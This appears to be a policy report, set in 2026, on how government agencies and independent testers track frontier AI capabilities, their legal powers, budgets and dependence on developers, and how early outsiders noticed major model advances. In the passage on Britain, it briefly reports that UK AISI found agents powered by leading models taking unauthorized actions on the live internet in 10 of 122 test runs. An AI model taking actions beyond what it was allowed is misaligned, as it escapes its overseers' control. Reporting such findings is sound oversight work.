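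In practice, the developer has more control than Koopman's complaint suggests. The NSA has to run a model to test it. It can run a released model without the developer's consent, but it has no obvious way to run one that a company keeps internal. The label is therefore compulsory mainly for models that the public can already use.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Another important change, according to BGR, added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their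 releases.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of the change. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on April 7. If partners first received it that day, a 30-day window would have opened on March 8, 12 days after internal use began. A 90-day window would have opened on January 7, almost seven weeks before staff had the early version, so either the government would have had to accept an unfinished model or Anthropic would have had to delay the release.

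The 30-day window is useful for preparing defenses against a model that is about to be released. It is much less useful for detecting a sudden advance, because it is counted back from a planned release date, and a model that the developer never intends to release has no such date. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that greatly accelerated AI research but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

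### Open-weight models and "access to all the models"

In August the White House told major developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that on the same day National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He argued that a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours.

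The government can still test open-weight models after their release, but with the exclusion it loses an organized chance to test them before the weights are public. The exclusion probably makes little difference to coverage of Chinese developers, which had little reason to give the NSA an early copy anyway. It matters more for American companies that release powerful open-weight models.

Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a company's online service, run a copy on government computers or test it on classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved or whether any had supplied an unreleased model. The order's 60-day deadline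 had passed, but his remarks didn't establish that the voluntary program was fully operating.

Agency staff still learn a good deal about a model's skills by using it as a working tool. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the model helps the NSA break into foreign networks, it could also help the agency learn more about Chinese AI developers, though no public evidence shows that the NSA has used it for this.

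Agencies can also lose such access, as parts of the NSA temporarily did with Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. The Defense Department was meanwhile fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military uses of the company's models. An agency that depends on a company for information about its models may lose that information when relations are worst.

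### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

U.S. intelligence agencies publish one general threat assessment each year. The latest, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), uses information available up to March 14, 2026, and focuses mainly on the following year. Its section on AI, about a page long, calls China the most capable competitor and says that China aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. The section also describes the use of AI in recent wars and the importance of advanced chips. It does not name any AI developer or model, or estimate how far apart the two countries are in AI.

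Little of this was new. The 2025 assessment had already said that China planned to become the most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reported, and the Chinese government had announced a similar goal in 2017. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three years of assessments. AI had become much more prominent by 2026, but the 2025 edition had already discussed Russia's use of it on the battlefield. The main change was that the 2026 edition barely mentioned AI-made disinformation and election interference, which had received considerable attention in the 2024 edition and the hearing that accompanied it.

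The treatment of hacking is now the most outdated part. The AI section says only that AI has the potential to influence cyber operations, and the section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI at all. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 18 days when the agencies stopped adding information, and Anthropic announced the model and its hacking skills 24 days after that cutoff.

The agencies may have told officials more in secret, and the assessment offers policymakers further information in a classified setting. But the public could learn far more about how Chinese and American models compared from the two evaluations CAISI had published by then.

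### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. On June 22, 2026, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

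This prediction was more urgent than anything in the March assessment, but it came 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when the central fact was already public. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described the statement as light on details. Most of the advice was standard, such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems, and the agencies acknowledged that these actions were "not new".

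The prediction is hard to score because the statement doesn't specify a skill, a model or a date. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could build complete exploits, arrived less than two months later and fits the warning well, but many weaker developments would have fit it too. A prediction such as "An open-weight model will build complete exploits without human help by the end of September" would have been more useful to a bank deciding how quickly to act, and anyone could have checked it.

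### The distillation advisory

The agencies' most detailed public document on AI developers is a joint advisory on Chinese distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published on September 8. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect civilian networks. In the advisory, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. The NSA (2026) listed only two items on its website under the tag "Frontier Models", this advisory and the Five Eyes statement.

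The main accusation was more than six months old. Lawfare recounts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported distillation attacks in February. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported on February 23 that Anthropic had named DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot and counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Just Security describes one network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

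Government accusations followed the companies' reports. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an April 23 White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The State Department then accused the same three companies in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

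The September advisory adds a list of the American models that companies targeted and describes how they disguised their requests, for instance by switching automatically to another route when one was blocked. It also says that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software development.

The advisory doesn't explain how the agencies learned which models DeepSeek and Moonshot had used. Much of the information could have come from American companies' records. Some may have come from another source, since the list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without OpenAI knowing. But Moonshot could also have used it through an American cloud service, so its presence on the list is weak evidence of spying.

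Some of the dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5 among these models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. Errors like this matter more in a document whose evidence is secret, because readers have little else to judge its reliability by.

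The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't establish this, since ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But companies can use distilled answers in post-training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique when the original model's developer permits it, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out.

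If the agencies are right, Chinese companies could often catch up quickly after an American release but would find it harder to leap ahead, because they would be learning from existing models. A sudden advance would then be more likely inside an American company than a Chinese one, and these agencies have a harder time detecting advances inside American companies.

### Britain and China

GCHQ is Britain's equivalent of the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre signed the Five Eyes statement. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main purpose of a bulk interception warrant must be to obtain overseas-related communications. Most leading developers are foreign to Britain, so in principle GCHQ has more freedom than the NSA to watch OpenAI or Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether GCHQ uses that freedom, and being caught could damage an alliance that British intelligence depends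 on.

Britain also publishes more about its government testers' findings. UK AISI, which is not an intelligence agency, disclosed in August 2026 that agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The NSA's benchmark results are classified, so the public may never see comparable figures from it.

China's agencies face fewer legal obstacles at home. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so officials could ask DeepSeek or Moonshot about an internal model and expect an answer. How much they know is less clear. The American advisory says only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that the advisory does not claim the government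 directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

Distillation is also a way to monitor a rival. A company that sends millions of requests to Claude learns in detail what Claude can do. But this works only for models the company can access, so Chinese companies, like other outsiders, cannot study an American developer's best model this way if the developer keeps it internal.

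### Judging agencies whose successes are secret

An intelligence agency can lose a source by revealing what that source provided. If the NSA announced that a Chinese developer's unreleased model had reached a particular score, the developer would look for the leak, change how its staff communicate and perhaps identify an informant. Good intelligence on unreleased models is therefore likely to stay secret for years, but failures can become public when a development visibly surprises officials.

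Secrecy can make the public record very misleading. Suppose the agencies gave timely warning of eight advances and missed four. If one success and three failures became public, outsiders would see a success rate of 25% when the true rate was 67%. Secrecy can also hide failures, and agencies that want larger budgets have a reason to hint at successes they can't describe.

Outsiders can still check whether a public warning told the public anything new, and by that test the agencies' record in 2026 is poor. They can also look at how officials behave, since an effective secret warning should lead to preparation. When DeepSeek released R1, senior officials from two administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* infers from this that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research to issue a warning, but outsiders would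 see much the same thing if the agencies had issued a warning and officials had ignored it.

The June executive order is weaker evidence of the same kind. Officials were preparing to sign a draft in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the agencies had warned of such a model long before, the government might have started a classified benchmark before April. But governments are often slow even when well informed, so the timing can't show what the agencies knew.

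## Legal powers, staff, money and independence of the monitoring bodies

The six bodies compared below work in the open, unlike intelligence agencies, whose secrecy makes them hard for outsiders to judge. Only the EU's body can legally make a developer hand over information. CAISI has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the fall of 2026, but this section uses its familiar name.

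| Body | Power to demand information | Staff | Annual budget | Funders | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None | Unknown | About $15 million in 2026 | US government | Assessments of Chinese models, testing guidance |
| UK AISI | None | More than three times CAISI's | About $80–90 million | UK government | Trend reports, cyber evaluations, research |
| EU AI Office and scientific panel | Documents, answers and access to models | More than 125 in 2025, plus up to 60 outside experts | Unknown | EU budget | Guidelines and a code of practice for developers |
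| Epoch AI | None | Unknown | Unknown | Mainly philanthropy, plus some work paid for by developers | Data, methods, benchmark scores |
| METR | None | Unknown | Unknown | Philanthropy | Time horizons, investigations, reviews of developers' risk reports |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | None | Unknown | Unknown | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which relies largely on philanthropy | Free research tools and data |

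### Voluntary agreements and compulsory powers

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous skills. These agreements can produce many evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40, including some of unreleased models.

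Developers set the terms of their cooperation with CAISI. If a company trains a much better model without disclosing it, CAISI can ask about the model, but the company can decline to answer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

UK AISI is in a similar legal position. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. In July 2026, Transformer reported that the institute still had no direct regulatory powers. A law of the kind Kyle described would stop companies from abandoning their commitments and make the institute harder to abolish. It would require companies to disclose internal models only if the agreements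 covered them.

The EU's AI Act gives much stronger powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through its AI Office. The office can demand a developer's technical documents. If these are not enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm across the EU), it can also test the model through the developer's online service or with access to the source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

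The scientific panel of independent experts can start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf.

The panel has no inside access to developers' work, so its first suspicion would often have to come from public evidence of the kind Epoch AI collects. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 used about 50 times that number, by Epoch AI's estimate, but DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but someone must first notice that it is unusually capable.

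The EU's powers also mostly cover only models put on the European market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will pass it, which could give early notice of a model they plan to sell in Europe. But the Act's preamble excludes most models that a company uses only internally. The Commission would therefore probably have no authority over a model that an American company built only for its researchers in California.

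### Budgets beside a developer's spending

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The figures are compatible because the AP's leaves out the loan. They imply that UK AISI's budget is about $80–90 million.

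Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing, or about $410,000 an hour. At that rate, CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 37 hours of Anthropic's computing, and UK AISI's for eight or nine days. Anthropic has expanded greatly since 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the monitoring bodies' disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than training one.

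Much of the difficulty is in hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, covering subjects such as cyber, chemical and biological risks, and none of them was hiring on September 30.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one for $100 million and one to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the center needs at least $84 million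 a year.

Obernolte's bill would make CAISI's position more secure but give it little new authority. A broader draft he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would have CAISI license outside auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but according to Transformer they could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

The private groups' budgets are harder to compare. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding program. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology started in 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That averages only $11 million a year, and the center does much more than track AI papers.

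### The June order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's executive order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

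Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) supported giving the NSA a role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models.

The pause was either short or never fully covered Chinese models. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between mid-July and mid-September, which means it released as many assessments of Chinese models in the 100 days after June 9 as in the eight months before. NIST also lists two later guidance documents, one on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with tasks. The Associated Press overstated the pause when it reported in November that CAISI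 had "stopped publishing its research".

Some material did disappear from CAISI's publications. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it has sections on general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, but none on censorship.

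CAISI's publications after June include no separate assessment of an American model, but such reports were already rare before the order to pause. When CAISI announced its 40 evaluations in May, it had published only three assessments of Chinese models and a few earlier tests of American ones, so most of its findings had stayed private. Nobody outside the government can tell how many more reports it would have released without the order.

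CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has run the center since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI formally reports to NIST's director. Critics fear the informal reporting could lead officials to soften or withhold findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

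### What other observers get from published results

CAISI can run tests that other observers can't. Its GLM-5.2 report, for example, includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that someone with only public access could not have tested. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, 16.5 points above GPT-5.5, and 80.1% on PortBench, 2.1 points above GPT-5.5. This suggests that its lead was much larger in building exploits than in rewriting software.

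The public can therefore learn something about American models from an assessment of a Chinese one. If CAISI kept these results inside the government, an independent group drawing a trend line would have to leave out the model, rely on its developer's scores or wait for another tester with special access.

Publication also lets others find mistakes. Fithian could question how METR measures progress because METR publishes detailed results, and scaling01 could compare CAISI's estimates of how far China lags with other indexes. When officials see only a classified score, fewer people can tell them that the test was too easy or the token budget too small.

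Attackers could learn from a full report which model is best at a particular kind of hacking, and published test questions can end up in training data. These risks justify keeping some details secret, but not withholding every score. CAISI already publishes PortBench results while keeping the tasks private, and it could delay publishing sensitive details until defenders have had time to prepare.

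Britain has moved toward regular publication. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. The Trends Report found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Regular reports like this help people who can't test the models themselves, though the government cautions that the results come from controlled tests and don't measure real-world risk.

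### Dependence on the companies being tested

The main pressure on testers comes from their dependence on developers for access. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher who said testers have to stay on developers' good side, told Axios that short testing windows and limited connections both stem from relying on voluntary access. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may get less time with the next model. No public record shows how often fear of losing access changes what testers write, and softened wording would be hard to detect.

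Money can also damage trust, as happened with Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI paid for its development, but Epoch AI did not say so when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

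Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that the organization should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI as a check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one announced in December, and the computing budgets may have differed too, so the score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But a verbal promise from the company being tested was too weak a safeguard for a benchmark that outsiders use to measure that company's progress.

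METR says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free model access and computing credits. This keeps it from depending on their fees, but the companies could still withdraw the access and credits. UK AISI runs its tests with public money, but Anthropic and Amazon Web Services have contributed to its Alignment Project, a grant program for outside researchers.

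Organizations funded by philanthropy can look independent of one another but share a donor, and that donor can have ties to an AI developer. Coefficient Giving has supported both Epoch AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that reported on CAISI's troubles. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties don't show that any of these organizations' findings are biased.

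Staff move between monitoring bodies and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. In the same year, Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI agents. Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety at CAISI, used to run a research team at OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, but a ban on hiring from developers would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. The EU requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI developers, which is easier to require of part-time advisers than of a whole testing staff.

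CAISI also gets some of its tests from industry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The government chose the subject, and the questions are held out. But Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by one developer helped write a government test for all developers. CAISI could reduce this conflict of interest by running the test itself and having outside chemists review the questions.

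Harder tests will make the shortage of money worse. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 new tasks that each take a professional 40 hours, and pays three people $100 an hour to attempt every task. The human comparison alone costs 50 × 40 × 3 × $100 = $600,000, or 4% of CAISI's budget, before anyone has written the tasks or run a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model can do harm before training ends. This would give earlier warning but require more staff and much deeper access than developers now usually give.

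### Civilian and intelligence testers

The June executive order created a second center of testing in the US government by assigning classified cyber benchmarking to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. CAISI continued its mostly unclassified work at the Commerce Department. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A month later, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

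CAISI already had ways to work with other government agencies. It runs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from across the government take part in evaluations and give feedback, and its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. It is harder to decide whose results should guide government decisions. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision.

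Poor coordination could waste time in the 30-day window before a release. If the NSA and CAISI each need two weeks alone with a model, they use up almost the whole window, and if they test at the same time, they may repeat each other's work. They could also both fail to measure how well a model does AI research, the skill most likely to speed up further progress. The NSA's benchmark covers hacking, while CAISI's mandate emphasizes cyber, biological and chemical risks. CAISI is free to test AI research ability, but neither body has made it a stated priority.

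UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, and in September 2025 it appointed a former GCHQ chief AI officer as interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These connections make it easier for warnings to reach people who can act on them, but they also tie the institute closely to the government of the day. The institute has still continued to publish cyber results, which suggests that a civilian tester can work with an intelligence agency without keeping all its findings secret.

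## How early outsiders noticed four major advances

A monitoring body's money and legal powers are useful only if they produce warnings in time. Four advances allow a rough check of how well outsiders have done: DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the unreleased OpenAI model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026.

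An outsider gets credit only for a dated statement, made before the event, that named the developer, the ability or the pace of progress. For example, "DeepSeek will soon match OpenAI's reasoning models" would count, but "China is getting better at AI" would not.

Without such a rule, hindsight makes almost everything look like a sign. The Cipher Brief lists clues to DeepSeek's rise that were public from 2023, including admiring profiles in the Chinese press and a 1,950-square-meter office. It also cites computing subsidies of up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year that DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, offered developers. By its own account, the article compiled this list with hindsight. Many of the companies behind China's 302 registered generative AI services must also have had good press, large offices and local subsidies. An analyst who flagged every such company would have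 raised far more false alarms than correct warnings.

Looking only at famous surprises distorts the record in the other direction, because people remember advances that surprised them more than those that were forecast accurately. For example, the straight line that Ho and colleagues drew through scores from before September 2024 came close to predicting the scores of the next year's models. Correct forecasts also need some caution. Someone who predicts a major advance every month will eventually be right, so a correct forecast is more impressive if the same person's other forecasts also held up.

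### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The company had attracted attention in May 2024 with its V2 model, which cost about a seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo and set off a price war among Chinese developers. By July, SemiAnalysis's chief analyst had said the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had praised DeepSeek's researchers and predicted that the world would have to take Chinese models as seriously as Chinese drones and electric cars. Clark identified the developer about six months before R1's release, though he didn't say what it would build.

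ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with the company's founder, came closer. Its introduction called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and reported that an early version of R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. The article was out by December 31, 2024, when *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) summarized it, so ChinaTalk had named the developer and the ability at least 20 days before the full release. DeepSeek had put the preview online itself, so this was not especially hard, and anyone in Washington could have learned the same.

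The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as fall 2024, but their superiors seem to have learned little from this. American technology stocks fell on January 27, and the next day Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the week-old administration looked as surprised as investors.

In her 2025 interview for the Hoover Institution, Zegart said that DeepSeek had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but none of the AI faculty at Stanford, who had followed the company for a couple of years. She said this months after the event, so this section does not credit the professors with noticing early. Her account also conflicts with others on whether experts in general were surprised. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, wrote that the chatbot stunned many researchers, and The Cipher Brief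 says that many leading American developers professed surprise.

These accounts may describe surprise at different things. Fist (2025), who directs emerging technology policy at IFP, told a House science subcommittee in April 2025 that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. V3, the model released just before R1, roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. But DeepSeek reported a chip cost of $5.6 million, about a tenth of the cost of comparable American models. Fist also cites research showing that the cost of developing a model at a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year. Over eight months, that trend would reduce the cost by a factor of:

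4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5

Someone who extended the trend would have expected a model like V3 to cost about 40% of the earlier amount, but DeepSeek reported about 10%. A specialist could therefore have foreseen a model this good without foreseeing how little it would cost.

Fist's main complaint was that the government lacked people who could have told officials any of this. DeepSeek had published its research, he said, yet Washington's first reaction relied entirely on the company's own analysis of its models. He compared the episode with Huawei's 2023 release of a phone containing an advanced Chinese-made chip, which had also caught Washington off guard. He proposed a dedicated technical team that would:

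- predict what unreleased models can do from research, code, model weights and indirect signs
- interpret the specifications of foreign chips and what their makers disclose
- combine information from intelligence agencies and leading American developers
- forecast the consequences for national security, especially in hacking and biology
- advise on policies that need deep technical knowledge, such as the limits used in export controls

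The team would need people who had worked on frontier-scale models. Many of them are in their twenties, and almost none work for the government, where the median scientist or engineer is over 45. Fist suggested housing the team at NIST, perhaps within the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

The important facts in the DeepSeek case were public, so it supports his diagnosis better than it supports a call for more spying. CAISI has since done part of the job by testing Chinese models. But its published assessments all came after the models were released, so they don't show whether anyone in government can yet predict what an unreleased model will do. A better team would also need officials willing to listen to it before a crisis.

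### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders had much less information about Mythos Preview, because only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use an early version. On March 26, 2026, after internal use had begun but before the announcement, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft named the model and described it as far ahead of other models in cyber capabilities.

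Outsiders learned of the developer and the ability from the leak, 12 days before the announcement but 30 days after internal use began. The leak was a lucky accident, and satellite images, chip counts and benchmarks played no part in it.

Governments gave no public hint of such a model. In their threat assessment, which used information up to March 14, US intelligence agencies said only that AI had the potential to influence cyber operations. In UK AISI's December 2025 trend, the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete doubled about every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would have been only about 1.4 times as long by April. UK AISI later described the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that month as large jumps.

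Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress at hacking in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the scores models had reached by the end of the year. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the actual 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low.

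The model's general ability would have been easier to foresee. METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, at about 12 hours. If horizons were doubling every four months, the best model two months later would have had a horizon of:

12 × 2^(2/4) ≈ 17 hours

METR's later figure for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, was therefore on or above the trend. This calculation was made after the event, so it doesn't count as a prediction, but an observer could have made it in February. That observer would have expected a model of roughly this general ability by April, but would have had no reason to expect one so good at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic would decide against a general release.

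### Kimi K3

Moonshot was easier to watch because it had released a series of strong models. In December 2025, CAISI ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking first among Chinese models, identifying the right developer seven months before K3 appeared on July 16, 2026. In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and catching up, which proved close to K3's position on broad tests 14 months later.

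By the summer of 2026, however, Americans were relying on longer estimates of China's lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that companies and policymakers had taken comfort in a lag of six to 12 months. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's next assessment, which implied a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2, came out the day after Moonshot released K3.

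The first reaction to K3 went to the other extreme. K3 topped Arena's web development ranking, and *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (flanders-china.be) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to something like "a matter of weeks".

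Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) was more careful on launch day. It noted that K3 had been available for only hours, that outsiders could not yet run it themselves, and that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might exaggerate how well it did ordinary work. In a joint British and American test a week later, K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking. Estimates of its overall lag collected by scaling01 ranged from just over one month to just over five.

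The estimate of six to 12 months was too long on all of those broad measures, but "weeks" was right only for some kinds of work. Asking which tasks mattered would have made an observer less complacent in June and less alarmed in July.

The belief that Chinese developers improve mainly by distilling American models may have encouraged the complacency, since copying should always leave them some distance behind. After K3's launch, Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance, even though his company had complained about distillation. The American agencies later claimed that Moonshot trained K3 partly on data from Fable 5. Both claims could be true, since a developer can copy and innovate at the same time.

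Intelligence agencies may also have expected slower progress. In late June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, citing unnamed officials, reported that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models faster than the agencies had anticipated. The article appeared the same week as the Five Eyes statement, about three weeks before K3.

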